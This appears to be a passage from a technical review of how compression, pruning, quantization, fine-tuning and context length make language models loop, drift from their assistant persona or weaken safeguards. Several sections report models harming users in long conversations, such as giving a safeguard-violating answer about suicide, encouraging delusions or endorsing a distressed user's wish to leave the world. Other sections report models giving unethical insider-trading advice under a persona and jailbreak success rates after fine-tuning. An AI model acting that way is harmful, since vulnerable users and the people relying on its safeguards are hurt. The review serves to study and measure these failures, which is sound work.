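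Losses can be small even over much longer outputs. Song and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens and kept a quarter of the generated cache. RPC lowered the distilled Qwen-7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.5% to 52.9%, while H2O lowered it to 45.0% and TOVA to 31.7%. The larger QwQ-32B lost only 1.2 points with RPC.

But when Zhu and colleagues tested RPC on the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same competition, also at about a quarter of the cache, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. The full-cache scores differ too, so the two tests must have used different settings, and with only 30 problems, chance could have affected the results considerably. Each group was also comparing its own method with rivals. RPC may lose little accuracy over long outputs, but these two results don't give an engineer enough evidence to rely on that.

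### Answers that compression breaks

Average scores don't show which answers a compressed cache has changed. To identify them, the benchmark *KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2027) pairs every compressed run with a full-cache run on the same question. The researchers ran 2,600 questions through Qwen3-8B with the full cache, then repeated them with eight compression methods, most of them at three strengths. The prompts and scoring stayed the same, and the model always chose the most probable token.

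The researchers ran every method on every question before picking out the answers that were right with the full cache and wrong after compression. This order matters because methods fail on different questions, so a test built from one method's failures would be unfair to that method and too easy on the others. The full-cache answer was right in 48,898 comparisons, and the answer after compression was wrong in 12,520 (26%) of them.

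The matching shows damage that average scores can hide. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, TOVA scored 29.0% with half the cache, compared with 29.5% for the full cache. But six of the 59 answers that were right with the full cache became wrong, and gains on other questions offset most of the loss. SnapKV and TOVA had similar average scores across the whole benchmark, 84.8 and 85.7, but in 11 of 12 combinations of test and strength, both methods broke fewer than 40% of the questions that at least one of them broke.

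StreamingLLM keeps the first tokens, which act as attention sinks, but it can still discard facts the model has to retrieve. On retrieval tasks with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, it made 30% of previously correct answers wrong when it kept three-quarters of the cache and 82% when it kept a quarter. Across all methods, 63% of failures occurred when the compressed cache had lost some or most of the evidence for the answer.

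In other failures, the evidence was still there but received too little attention. In 96 such cases, Qiu and colleagues increased attention to the surviving evidence, which corrected 28 answers. Increasing attention to the same number of unrelated positions corrected only six.

These tasks have long prompts and short answers, so *KVDiagnosis* can't detect a failure that begins late in an output. The matched design would work for long reasoning if testers also repeated the full-cache run to learn how many right answers turn wrong by chance. Reasoning models usually sample their tokens, so two full-cache runs can give different answers to the same question.

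### Loops after pruning

Pruned models have looped in very short tests. Lee and colleagues had Llama models continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens, before and after pruning. Width pruning removes parts of each layer, while depth pruning removes whole layers. The researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on Alpaca, a small set of instructions and answers, which is a common way to recover lost ability.

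| Share of outputs with loops | Unpruned model | Width-pruned model | Depth-pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sampled tokens | 5.9% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| With the most probable token every time | 26.6% | 63.1% | 63.7% |

Pruning more than doubled the loop rate in every comparison. Replacing two tokens prevented most loops in the earlier experiment, but that experiment used the unpruned model, so the same change might prevent a smaller share of loops in a pruned model.

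The replacement also can't fix loops during use, because the software would have to detect a loop before it started. Lee and colleagues instead used it to guide training. They let the pruned model write until it looped, cut the text just before the loop began, and had the unpruned model continue from there. They then trained the pruned model to give the unpruned model's continuation a higher probability than the loop. About 4,000 of these pairs worked nearly as well as 12,000. A second change made the pruned model follow the unpruned model more closely where the unpruned model was confident.

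For Llama-3.1-8B with 25% of its width removed, the two changes together reduced loops in 100-token outputs to 0.57%, from 7.3% with ordinary training on the original model's predictions. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.1, so a tester judging by perplexity would have chosen the model that looped more. The same changes also cut loops by more than 90% in three smaller pruned models, two of which the researchers had pruned with other methods.

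The repair didn't restore everything that pruning removed. When the researchers pruned 45% of the model's width instead of 35%, the repaired model's output still had little repetition, but its similarity to human text fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 is best.

These results also don't establish that the repaired model is safe over long outputs. If loops kept starting at 0.57% per 100 tokens, 87% of 36,000-token outputs would contain one. By the same calculation, the unpruned model would loop in almost every output of that length, so the rate on short Wikipedia passages is probably a poor guide to long agent runs, which differ greatly in length and content.

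### Pruned models that reason but don't stop

Reasoning models provide better evidence about longer outputs. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found that pruned models could still reach correct answers but increasingly failed to finish. Moderately pruned models still recognized where to stop when given correct reasoning written by the unpruned model. When generating freely, they kept returning to earlier reasoning and often never reached a stopping point. A teacher-forced test of stopping would therefore have missed this failure.

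In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), models with only one or two layers pruned often produced repeated expressions of self-doubt. One model found the right candidate for a MATH-500 problem and then kept rechecking options it had already ruled out. This resembles the overthinking that Lotfi and colleagues saw after quantization.

With more aggressive pruning, nearly every output can fail. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) tested TEAL, a method that skips part of the network's computation at each step, at 50% sparsity on MATH-500. Across four models, 96% to 99% of outputs collapsed into repetition. They typically began coherently, then repeated a short fragment until they reached the length limit. In a problem about two dice, the output reached the correct value but never gave it as the answer, and ran to 28,560 characters. The paper's own method reduced the collapse rate to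 below 10% at the same sparsity, so sparsity alone doesn't determine the risk.

Engineers often combine pruning with quantization, making it harder to tell which one caused a loop. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) separated their effects in a model divided into many subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Removing three-quarters of the experts raised the share of problems that ended in a loop at the length limit by 36.7 percentage points. Reducing the unpruned model's weights from 4 bits to 2 added no loops. Alimaskina and colleagues found loops at 2 bits in models without experts, so the quantization result may not apply to other designs or quantization methods. A tester who finds loops in a model with both changes needs to test each change alone to learn which one to undo.

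## Does fine-tuned behaviour hold in long outputs and conversations?

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to break down in long outputs, and the behaviour it taught can wear off as the output grows. Small reasoning models trained to imitate a larger one often break down by getting stuck in loops when the software always picks the most probable token. The evidence on behaviour wearing off is mixed. Some chat models drift out of character in emotional or philosophical conversations but hardly at all when coding, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Few studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning at more than one length, so it is often unclear whether fine-tuning caused a late failure.

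### Students that loop more than their teachers

Distillation is a form of fine-tuning in which a student model trains on text written by a teacher model, which is usually larger. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine reasoning models problems from two years of the AIME competition and sampled 20 answers of up to 30,000 tokens to each problem. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-word sequence at least 20 times. The table shows results for six of the models at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token.

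| Model | Role | Answers with loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Student of QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Student of QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

A student model that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. The OpenThinker3 students are also much smaller than QwQ-32B, and smaller models loop more. But size can't explain all of the extra looping, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is as large as QwQ-32B and loops nine times as often.

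Most of the models looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy ones. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated that they would produce it in plain text, so easy problems gave them more chances to get stuck. Some quantized and pruned models also reached the right answer and then didn't stop.

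It is less clear that reasoning training makes a loop more likely at any given token. Pipis and colleagues also tested four chat models, which looped less than the corresponding reasoning models. They stopped one of the four at 3,000 tokens and another at 14,000, leaving less room for loops. The other two had the full 30,000 tokens and still looped less, even though 10 repetitions were enough to count as a loop for chat models. But chat models also write shorter answers. If the chance of starting a loop were fixed at 0.00003 per token, 3% of 1,000-token answers would loop, compared with 36% of 15,000-token answers. Reasoning training could therefore make a rare failure common just by making the model write more.

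The cleanest before-and-after comparison is of a light round of additional reinforcement learning applied to Phi-4-reasoning. The model looped in 43% of its answers before this training and 45% after it, under the same limit and definition of looping, so the training neither caused the problem nor fixed it.

Providers usually recommend a temperature high enough to avoid most loops, so these figures overstate what a typical user would see. They matter more to engineers who set the temperature to zero to make runs easier to reproduce. At higher temperatures, loops largely disappeared, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

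### Why imitation can produce loops

Pipis and colleagues propose that a student may find steps forward harder to learn than steps back. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p and goes back to restate something with probability p. Going back is easy to imitate. The correct step depends on the problem, and a student that can't distinguish among n plausible steps does best in training by spreading the probability evenly over them:

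P(go back) = p

P(each step forward) = (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher moves forward 70% of the time. The student assigns each forward step a probability of only 14%, so going back, at 30%, is its most probable action and the one it always takes at temperature zero.

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In this example, the student moves forward on 10% of its attempts at a temperature of 0.2, 52% at 0.5 and 70% at 1. A higher temperature therefore gets the student out of the loop more often, but only one in five of its forward moves is correct at any temperature.

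In one experiment, small transformers were trained to find their way through a network in which five paths branch from one point and only one leads to the goal. The example walks used for training returned to the start 30% of the time. At temperature zero, the model kept moving back and forth between the start and the branching point. It reached the goal in 5.5% of trials, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the example walks also included some wrong paths, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at a temperature of 1, but it took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. With shorter paths, which made the right branch easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

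Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the task, the example walks took one of the five paths at random from the branching point. The model learned this almost perfectly, but it slightly favoured one or two paths and tended to favour the same ones each time it returned there. At temperature zero it kept retrying them and reached the goal in only 44% of trials. At every higher temperature tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time and took no longer than a perfect learner. Raising the temperature can therefore work well when the learning errors are small. When the training data was changed so that the example walks more often took paths not yet tried, the model stopped repeating itself and always reached the goal, even at temperature zero.

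Once a loop starts, each repetition makes the next more likely, as in pruned models. In the network task, adding looping walks to one in a thousand training examples was enough to produce this effect. This is a reason to remove even a few examples of looping output from fine-tuning data.

One real problem gives some support to the idea that hard steps cause loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student model, got stuck on a question about pairing letters. The researchers cut its answer just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue from there five times at temperature 0. Only the student looped, and it did so every time. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's contained a key insight, compared with one of the student's. At temperature 1, the student's count rose to eight, still far below the teacher's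 32.

### Conversations that pull a model out of character

Chat models learn to act as a helpful assistant during post-training, the fine-tuning that follows their initial training on large amounts of text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, moved away from that role. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a reviewer or a ghost, and computed

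axis = average activation in the usual role − average activation when playing characters

The further an activation lies along this axis, the closer the model is to its usual role.

Other language models then posed as users in 100 conversations in each of four areas, with up to 15 turns per conversation. When helping with code or writing, the tested models drifted only slightly and stayed within their usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users. Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, so the coding result is weak evidence about sessions that last for hours.

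The drift seems to depend more on what the user writes than on how long the conversation is. A statistical model based only on the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the language model's position on the axis. Requests for bounded tasks or technical explanations kept the language model near its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. If this is right, a short test that opens with messages that cause drift might reveal much of what a long one would. But the researchers didn't send the same message after conversations of different lengths, which would test the effect of length more directly.

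Models can also return to their usual role. In one conversation, researchers told Qwen3-32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, the model moved back into its normal range. When the user then asked for help getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the attempts. Unlike the rounding error in a coarsely stored recurrent state, this drift doesn't simply accumulate.

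To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum τ for the activation's position on the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of activation h along it, then

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Activation capping raises any activation below a threshold τ to τ and leaves higher ones unchanged. With τ = 10, an activation of 4 becomes 10, and one of 12 stays at 12. The researchers applied it at every token in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability benchmarks.

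There is much less evidence on long conversations. The researchers replayed a few conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but with the cap switched on. Qwen had originally encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, but with the cap it suggested healthier behaviour. Llama had endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but when capped it recognized the user's distress. These cases suggest that capping helps, but they don't provide a failure rate, and real users would have responded differently to the better answers.

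Capping is a form of steering, so it needs its own test over long conversations. The similar selective methods described earlier stayed coherent for ten turns, which is encouraging, but ten turns is still a short conversation.

The conversations also involved only finished chat models. They show that post-training doesn't keep a model firmly in its role, but they don't show that post-training caused the drift, since a model without that training might have drifted further.

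### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggested a suicide hotline at first but gave an answer that violated its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI gave no failure rates, but the admission is strong evidence that the problem occurred in real use, because a developer has little reason to invent such a weakness.

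An older explanation for why safety training is fragile was that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that models were much easier to lead into harmful answers when the opening words were compliant. They trained models on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. A model that can recover in the middle of an answer may still fail over a long conversation, because it starts a new answer on every turn, each time after a different set of messages.

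Later work has tried to make safety depend on the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training models to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. This addresses a different cause of late failure, in which the model may still refuse requests it recognizes as dangerous but fails to recognize that a harmless-looking question has become dangerous. For risks that build up over separate conversations, another model writes short safety notes that ChatGPT can use later.

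OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. It didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared an October version of GPT-5 with its predecessor in difficult conversations where users sought instructions for self-harm or suicide. The October version was safer, and its safety held up better as the conversations got longer. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in longer conversations that it had selected because failures were likely.

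The improvement has not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users held long, adversarial conversations with each model and a grader checked every reply. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant complied with the self-harm policy in 96.7% of replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for paying users in August, complied in 90.1%. On the standard self-harm benchmark, which scores only the final reply in a fixed conversation, the two models scored almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.4%.

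A tester who used only the standard benchmark would have missed the decline. The extended test also used tougher, more responsive users, so they, rather than the length, may have exposed the decline. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger emerged from the broader context.

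Per-reply scores can also make long conversations look safer than they are. If each reply failed independently, a model that complied in 96.7% of replies would commit at least one violation in 29% of ten-reply conversations, and a model that complied in 90.1% would do so in 65%. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but the gap between the models could still be much larger than the gap between their per-reply scores.

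A simpler approach is to prompt the model periodically during the conversation to keep it grounded. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, running 27 conversations of 12 turns with simulated users, some with these reminders. The reminders lowered the model's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single safety instruction did about as well, so the pilot found no sign that repeating the reminder helped. But with only nine user personas and 12 turns per conversation, it could easily have missed a benefit that would appear in longer conversations.

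### Personas that training holds in place

Fine-tuning can also make behaviour last longer than prompting does. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) had three large models simulate meetings of a court, a school board and a council committee. They either fine-tuned the models on transcripts of real participants or gave the original models detailed descriptions and examples. A classifier guessed which participant each simulated remark was meant to imitate, and the researchers compared its accuracy over the first and last tenths of each meeting.

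The average change in accuracy, ignoring its direction, was 0.128 for the prompted models and 0.080 for the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned version changed less in 12 of 18 comparisons. The prompted models mostly became less recognizable, which fits with the steering experiment where a written instruction lost some of its effect over 20 turns. Several fine-tuned models became more recognizable. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that this happened because later turns, with more dialogue before them, looked more like the training examples.

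The result is weaker than the averages suggest. If the two approaches were equally stable and the comparisons independent, one or the other would still come out ahead in at least 12 of the 18 about a quarter of the time. Most of the prompted models' drift came from four comparisons, all involving the court hearings, the smallest of the three data sets. In the other 14, the average change works out at about 0.058 for the prompted models and 0.072 for the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models usually changed more on another measure, whether a remark could plausibly have come from the intended speaker, mostly by becoming more convincing.

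The simulations also kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens of dialogue, so even long meetings couldn't show whether a persona fades as the context grows. They provide little evidence about safety training, since imitating a councillor's way of speaking is a different task from refusing harmful requests.

Apart from output length, the type of fine-tuning also affects a persona. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmless tasks, such as mathematics and legal reasoning, using six training objectives. They then tested whether the models endorsed statements associated with narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, endorsement had clearly increased under three of the objectives, including ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the example answers.

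Two objectives produced no statistically significant change. One, ORPO, combines supervised training with a preference for safe answers over unsafe ones. The other adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = task loss + λ × D(new model, original model)

where D is the KL divergence between their predictions and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The paper prints a minus sign, which would reward moving away if training minimized the loss.)

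Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, didn't follow the same pattern. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning, averaged over different amounts of training. ORPO had the lowest rate, at 6.8%. A developer can't assume that keeping a persona stable also protects the model's other safeguards. Developers also can't use these results to predict behaviour on the hundredth turn of a conversation, because the persona drift here grew with the amount of training.

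### Which comparisons can isolate fine-tuning

*Point of Order* comes closest to comparing models before and after fine-tuning at more than one length. OpenAI's October 2025 report compares two versions of a model, both of which had already had safety training.

| Evidence | Before and after fine-tuning? | More than one length? |
|---|---|---|
| Loops in reasoning models (Pipis and colleagues) | Partly, with different limits for some models | No, loops counted per answer |
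| Drift from the usual role (Lu and colleagues) | No, finished chat models only | Yes, up to 15 turns |
| Safeguards in GPT-5 (OpenAI, October 2025) | Between two safety-trained versions | Yes |
| Long conversations after safety updates (OpenAI, May 2026) | Between versions with and without the updates | No, results for long conversations combined |
| Simulated self-harm conversations (OpenAI, August 2026) | No, different models | No, all replies combined |
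| Simulated meetings (Merrill and Srivastava) | Yes, prompted against fine-tuned | Yes, first and last tenths, with a short context |
| Training objectives (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Yes | No, only the amount of training varied |

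## How much do unmodified models degrade as the context grows?

Unmodified models often get worse as the context grows, but how much varies widely by model and task. GPT-4o's average score on one set of tasks fell from 83% to 38% when the required output grew from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. Some newer models show almost no decline on the few tests that include them.

Before blaming an intervention for a late failure, a tester needs to know how often the unmodified model fails. In the Conrad experiment, half of the passages degenerated without steering. Subtracting the baseline's failures isn't enough, because the difference can grow with length even when the intervention's effect on the hazard is constant. Suppose an unmodified model completes 99% of 1,000-token outputs and 50% of 100,000-token outputs, and an intervention doubles its hazard at every token. The modified model then completes about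 98% and 25%, so the gap grows from one point to 25. To show that damage from the intervention builds up, a tester would have to show that the ratio of the modified model's hazard to the unmodified model's rises with position.

### Four causes of a falling curve

| Cause | Error rate per step | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to err | Stays the same | Score every step, not only the whole output |
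| Harder later steps | Rises | Compare equally difficult steps at different positions |
| More text to search | Rises | Supply a correct history and vary its length |
| Earlier mistakes in view | Rises after mistakes | Fix the length and vary the share of mistakes |

Interventions can make each cause worse. Cache compression, for example, is most likely to matter where the model has to search a long text.

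*LongProc* (Ye, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 models on tasks with a fixed procedure, such as following a chain of connections between cities. The required outputs were about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens long. If a model's error rate per entry were constant, its results on shorter outputs would predict its results on longer ones. Most models did worse than this prediction, so their error rate must have risen. On the city task, GPT-4o got 77% of the outputs right when they averaged 2,000 tokens. At 5,800 tokens it got 34% right, while a constant error rate would have given 47%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception and roughly matched the constant-rate prediction on two tasks.

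However, longer outputs usually came with longer inputs. In the city task, the average input grew from 4,800 to 12,000 tokens between those two levels. In a number puzzle whose inputs stayed at 5,600 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B scored 96%, 87% and 55% at the three levels. A constant error rate fitted to the first score predicts similar results for the other two, 87% and 59%. A distilled 70-billion-parameter reasoning model fell further on the longest puzzles, to 47%, mostly because it ran out of tokens. It finished only 51% of those puzzles, and 92% of its finished answers were right.

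Ye and colleagues gave models the correct text for the earlier part of an output and had them write the next quarter, so that the models' own earlier mistakes could not affect the result. Accuracy still fell in the later quarters on both tasks. Every step in the city task is the same kind of lookup, so the growing amount of text is the most likely cause. The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but testers could use the same method on any model.

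*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated the causes of degradation within single runs of 400 steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record and had to copy its code, add two numbers and write how many records it had processed. If it had seen the code before, it had to say so instead of giving the sum. Over 20 runs without written reasoning, errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. The rate of copying and addition errors changed little, and the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

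Recognition errors rose because later steps were harder, not because the model got worse at equally hard ones. For codes last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The added errors were missed repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can't occur early in a run, and false alarms on new codes, which rose from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740 as the list of codes grew. A test that stopped at step 149 would have contained none of the long-distance repeats.

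Adding text could also cause errors in a task the model had seemed to do perfectly. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message, the model's count was wrong in all 20 runs. Serval tested the model only with 4-bit weights, never at full precision, so quantization may have contributed to any of these errors.

### Mistakes the model can see

Sinha and colleagues tested the fourth cause directly by planting errors in the history of their running-total experiment. In the runs without planted errors, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have been free of mistakes. Smaller models also lost accuracy when the history was fully correct, so both the length of the context and the mistakes in it hurt their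 performance.

Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but their accuracy fell when they also had to keep a running total. Some of these unmodified models showed delayed failures, doing the full task perfectly for 100 turns and then beginning to fail as it continued.

Deleting old turns from the context helped, because the task required only the latest total. Asking models to recheck their totals was less successful. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and they then failed more sharply.

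A single planted mistake can also persist. In another experiment, Serval raised one of the model's counts by 10 and let the run continue. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When it was given the correct count before each message, it recovered within two steps in all 20.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% involved something similar, such as an agent misjudging its progress because of its own earlier output. These judgements are subjective, and the failures might have had other causes.

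Newer evidence makes it less reassuring that Qwen3 models ignored the planted errors when they reasoned before answering. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table gives accuracy as a simple average over four mathematics competitions.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
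|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The paper lists identical scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one competition, which may be a copying error, so the GPT-5 row is the safer guide to stronger models. The four competitions contributed only 60 problems, chosen because the models that supplied the drafts solved each one only some of the time. The drafts came from open-weight models, so for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the mistakes they were given were not their own.

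The two results for Qwen3 probably differ because of what the mistakes contained. A wrong running total is just a number, and the model can do the next addition without relying on the earlier ones, whereas a wrong solution contains reasoning that the model can follow again. In a number game where the researchers could measure how similar solutions were, attempts made after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than attempts made without one. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy.

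GPT-OSS-20B also became gradually less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate. *FoE* (2026) describes a similar process within a single reasoning trace, where models reuse a wrong value in later steps and their apparent corrections often change the wording but keep the value. An intervention that causes a few more mistakes could therefore harm long reasoning more than the running-total result suggests, at least in smaller models.

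### Outputs that end early or change from run to run

A model can also fail a long task by not writing enough. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOLTBench, a benchmark that tests models on writing documents of 5 to 500 sections and runs every prompt five times. No model completed a request for more than 50 sections. Some stopped early, some jumped from the first few sections to the last, and others repeated themselves. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

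For a 100-section story, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words, with a standard deviation of 34% of that average. LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long outputs, averaged 6,320 words with a standard deviation of 45%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's standard deviation was only 2% because it stopped almost immediately every time, averaging 176 words.

This variation makes single comparisons unreliable. If the standard deviation of length between runs of the same model is 34% of the average, the difference between one baseline run and one modified run has a standard deviation of 48% of the average, even if the modification has no effect on length. A tester would need about 45 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in length on that prompt.

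A model that stops early may still be able to continue. In one experiment, He and colleagues changed the sampling so that the model couldn't end before the last section and was pushed to start a new section once the current one was long enough. Qwen2.5-7B's average length on the story rose from 445 words to 15,651, while judged quality stayed about the same. An intervention that makes a model less likely to stop might therefore expose late failures that the unmodified model avoids by ending early.

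### Persona drift in coding sessions

The evidence on newer models is mostly about their manner rather than their accuracy. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, measured how real coding sessions change the way a model talks about itself. They copied the context at some point in a session, asked an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discarded the copy. The original session continued undisturbed. Another model scored the answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means that it fully fits the usual assistant manner, for example by disclaiming personal preferences. Then

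drift = average score after meaningless filler − average score after the real session

The filler has the same length and turn structure as the session text, so this measure captures the effect of the context's content and excludes most of the effect of its length.

The main comparison used a session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Of 23 models from 10 organisations, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 positions, average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Answers to simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, showed almost no drift.

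Claude wrote the session, so the scores for most of the 23 models measure how they react to another model's text. Nobody has tested all 23 on sessions of their own.

Drift began at different points even within one family of models.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
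| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about 0.4 points either way. Opus 4.1 looks stable, but in the main comparison it averaged only 0.88 out of 3 even after filler, so it had little room to fall. Sonnet 4.5 fell to an average of 0.83 after the real session, close to Opus 4.1's average after filler.

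A larger analysis covered 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the main model. Drift was already present at the first measured point, so a moderately short test would have caught it. Drift then declined slightly, which fits the earlier idea that it settles at a stable level. Coding software often compacts a long session by replacing old history with a summary. This didn't reliably reset drift, which changed by an average of only −0.03 across 169 compactions.

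The measured drift depends heavily on the judge. Sonnet 5's average drift was 0.17 with the main judge but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so even its direction depended on the judge. The judges' scores did agree on which models drifted more. Among the models that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01, so newer models do not all drift less.

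Drift also affected how well the four older Claude models followed instructions. When asked for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting, they complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after the real session than after filler. But the real session helped models choose better arguments for their next tool call, presumably because text from the same task contained the file names and error messages they needed.

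A reminder of about 78 tokens largely removed the drift. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a one-line command. In ten sessions, it raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect lasted for at least 100 messages. Exchanges of the same form on unrelated topics, such as unit conversion, raised the score to at most 2.16.

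Much of this gain may come from the reminder's wording. The reminder tells the model to disclaim preferences, and the judge rewards disclaimers, so a high score shows that the model followed a recent instruction, but not that anything else about the session had returned to normal. On strict output formats not covered by the reminder, the reminder raised compliance from 82% to 90%, and the exchange about unit conversions raised it to 89%.

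### Where unguided conversations end up

Two models talking to each other have no user to bring them back to a task. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply to a vector representing its meaning and style, then removed the part due to the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started close together and moved toward a region typical of that model. The same pattern appeared when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

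When different models debated, they became more alike, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners picked up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

The numerical evidence for separate regions is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's score divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and any value above 1 counts as separation. But that distance includes the spread of both groups, so two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Five of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 2.05. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence, though neither shows what happens after turn 20.

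Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols in about nine out of ten conversations. A tester who saw a steered or quantized copy do this might easily call it degeneration caused by the intervention. Running the unmodified model for the same number of turns would show that it does this too.

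## How much does the length of the test change the verdict?

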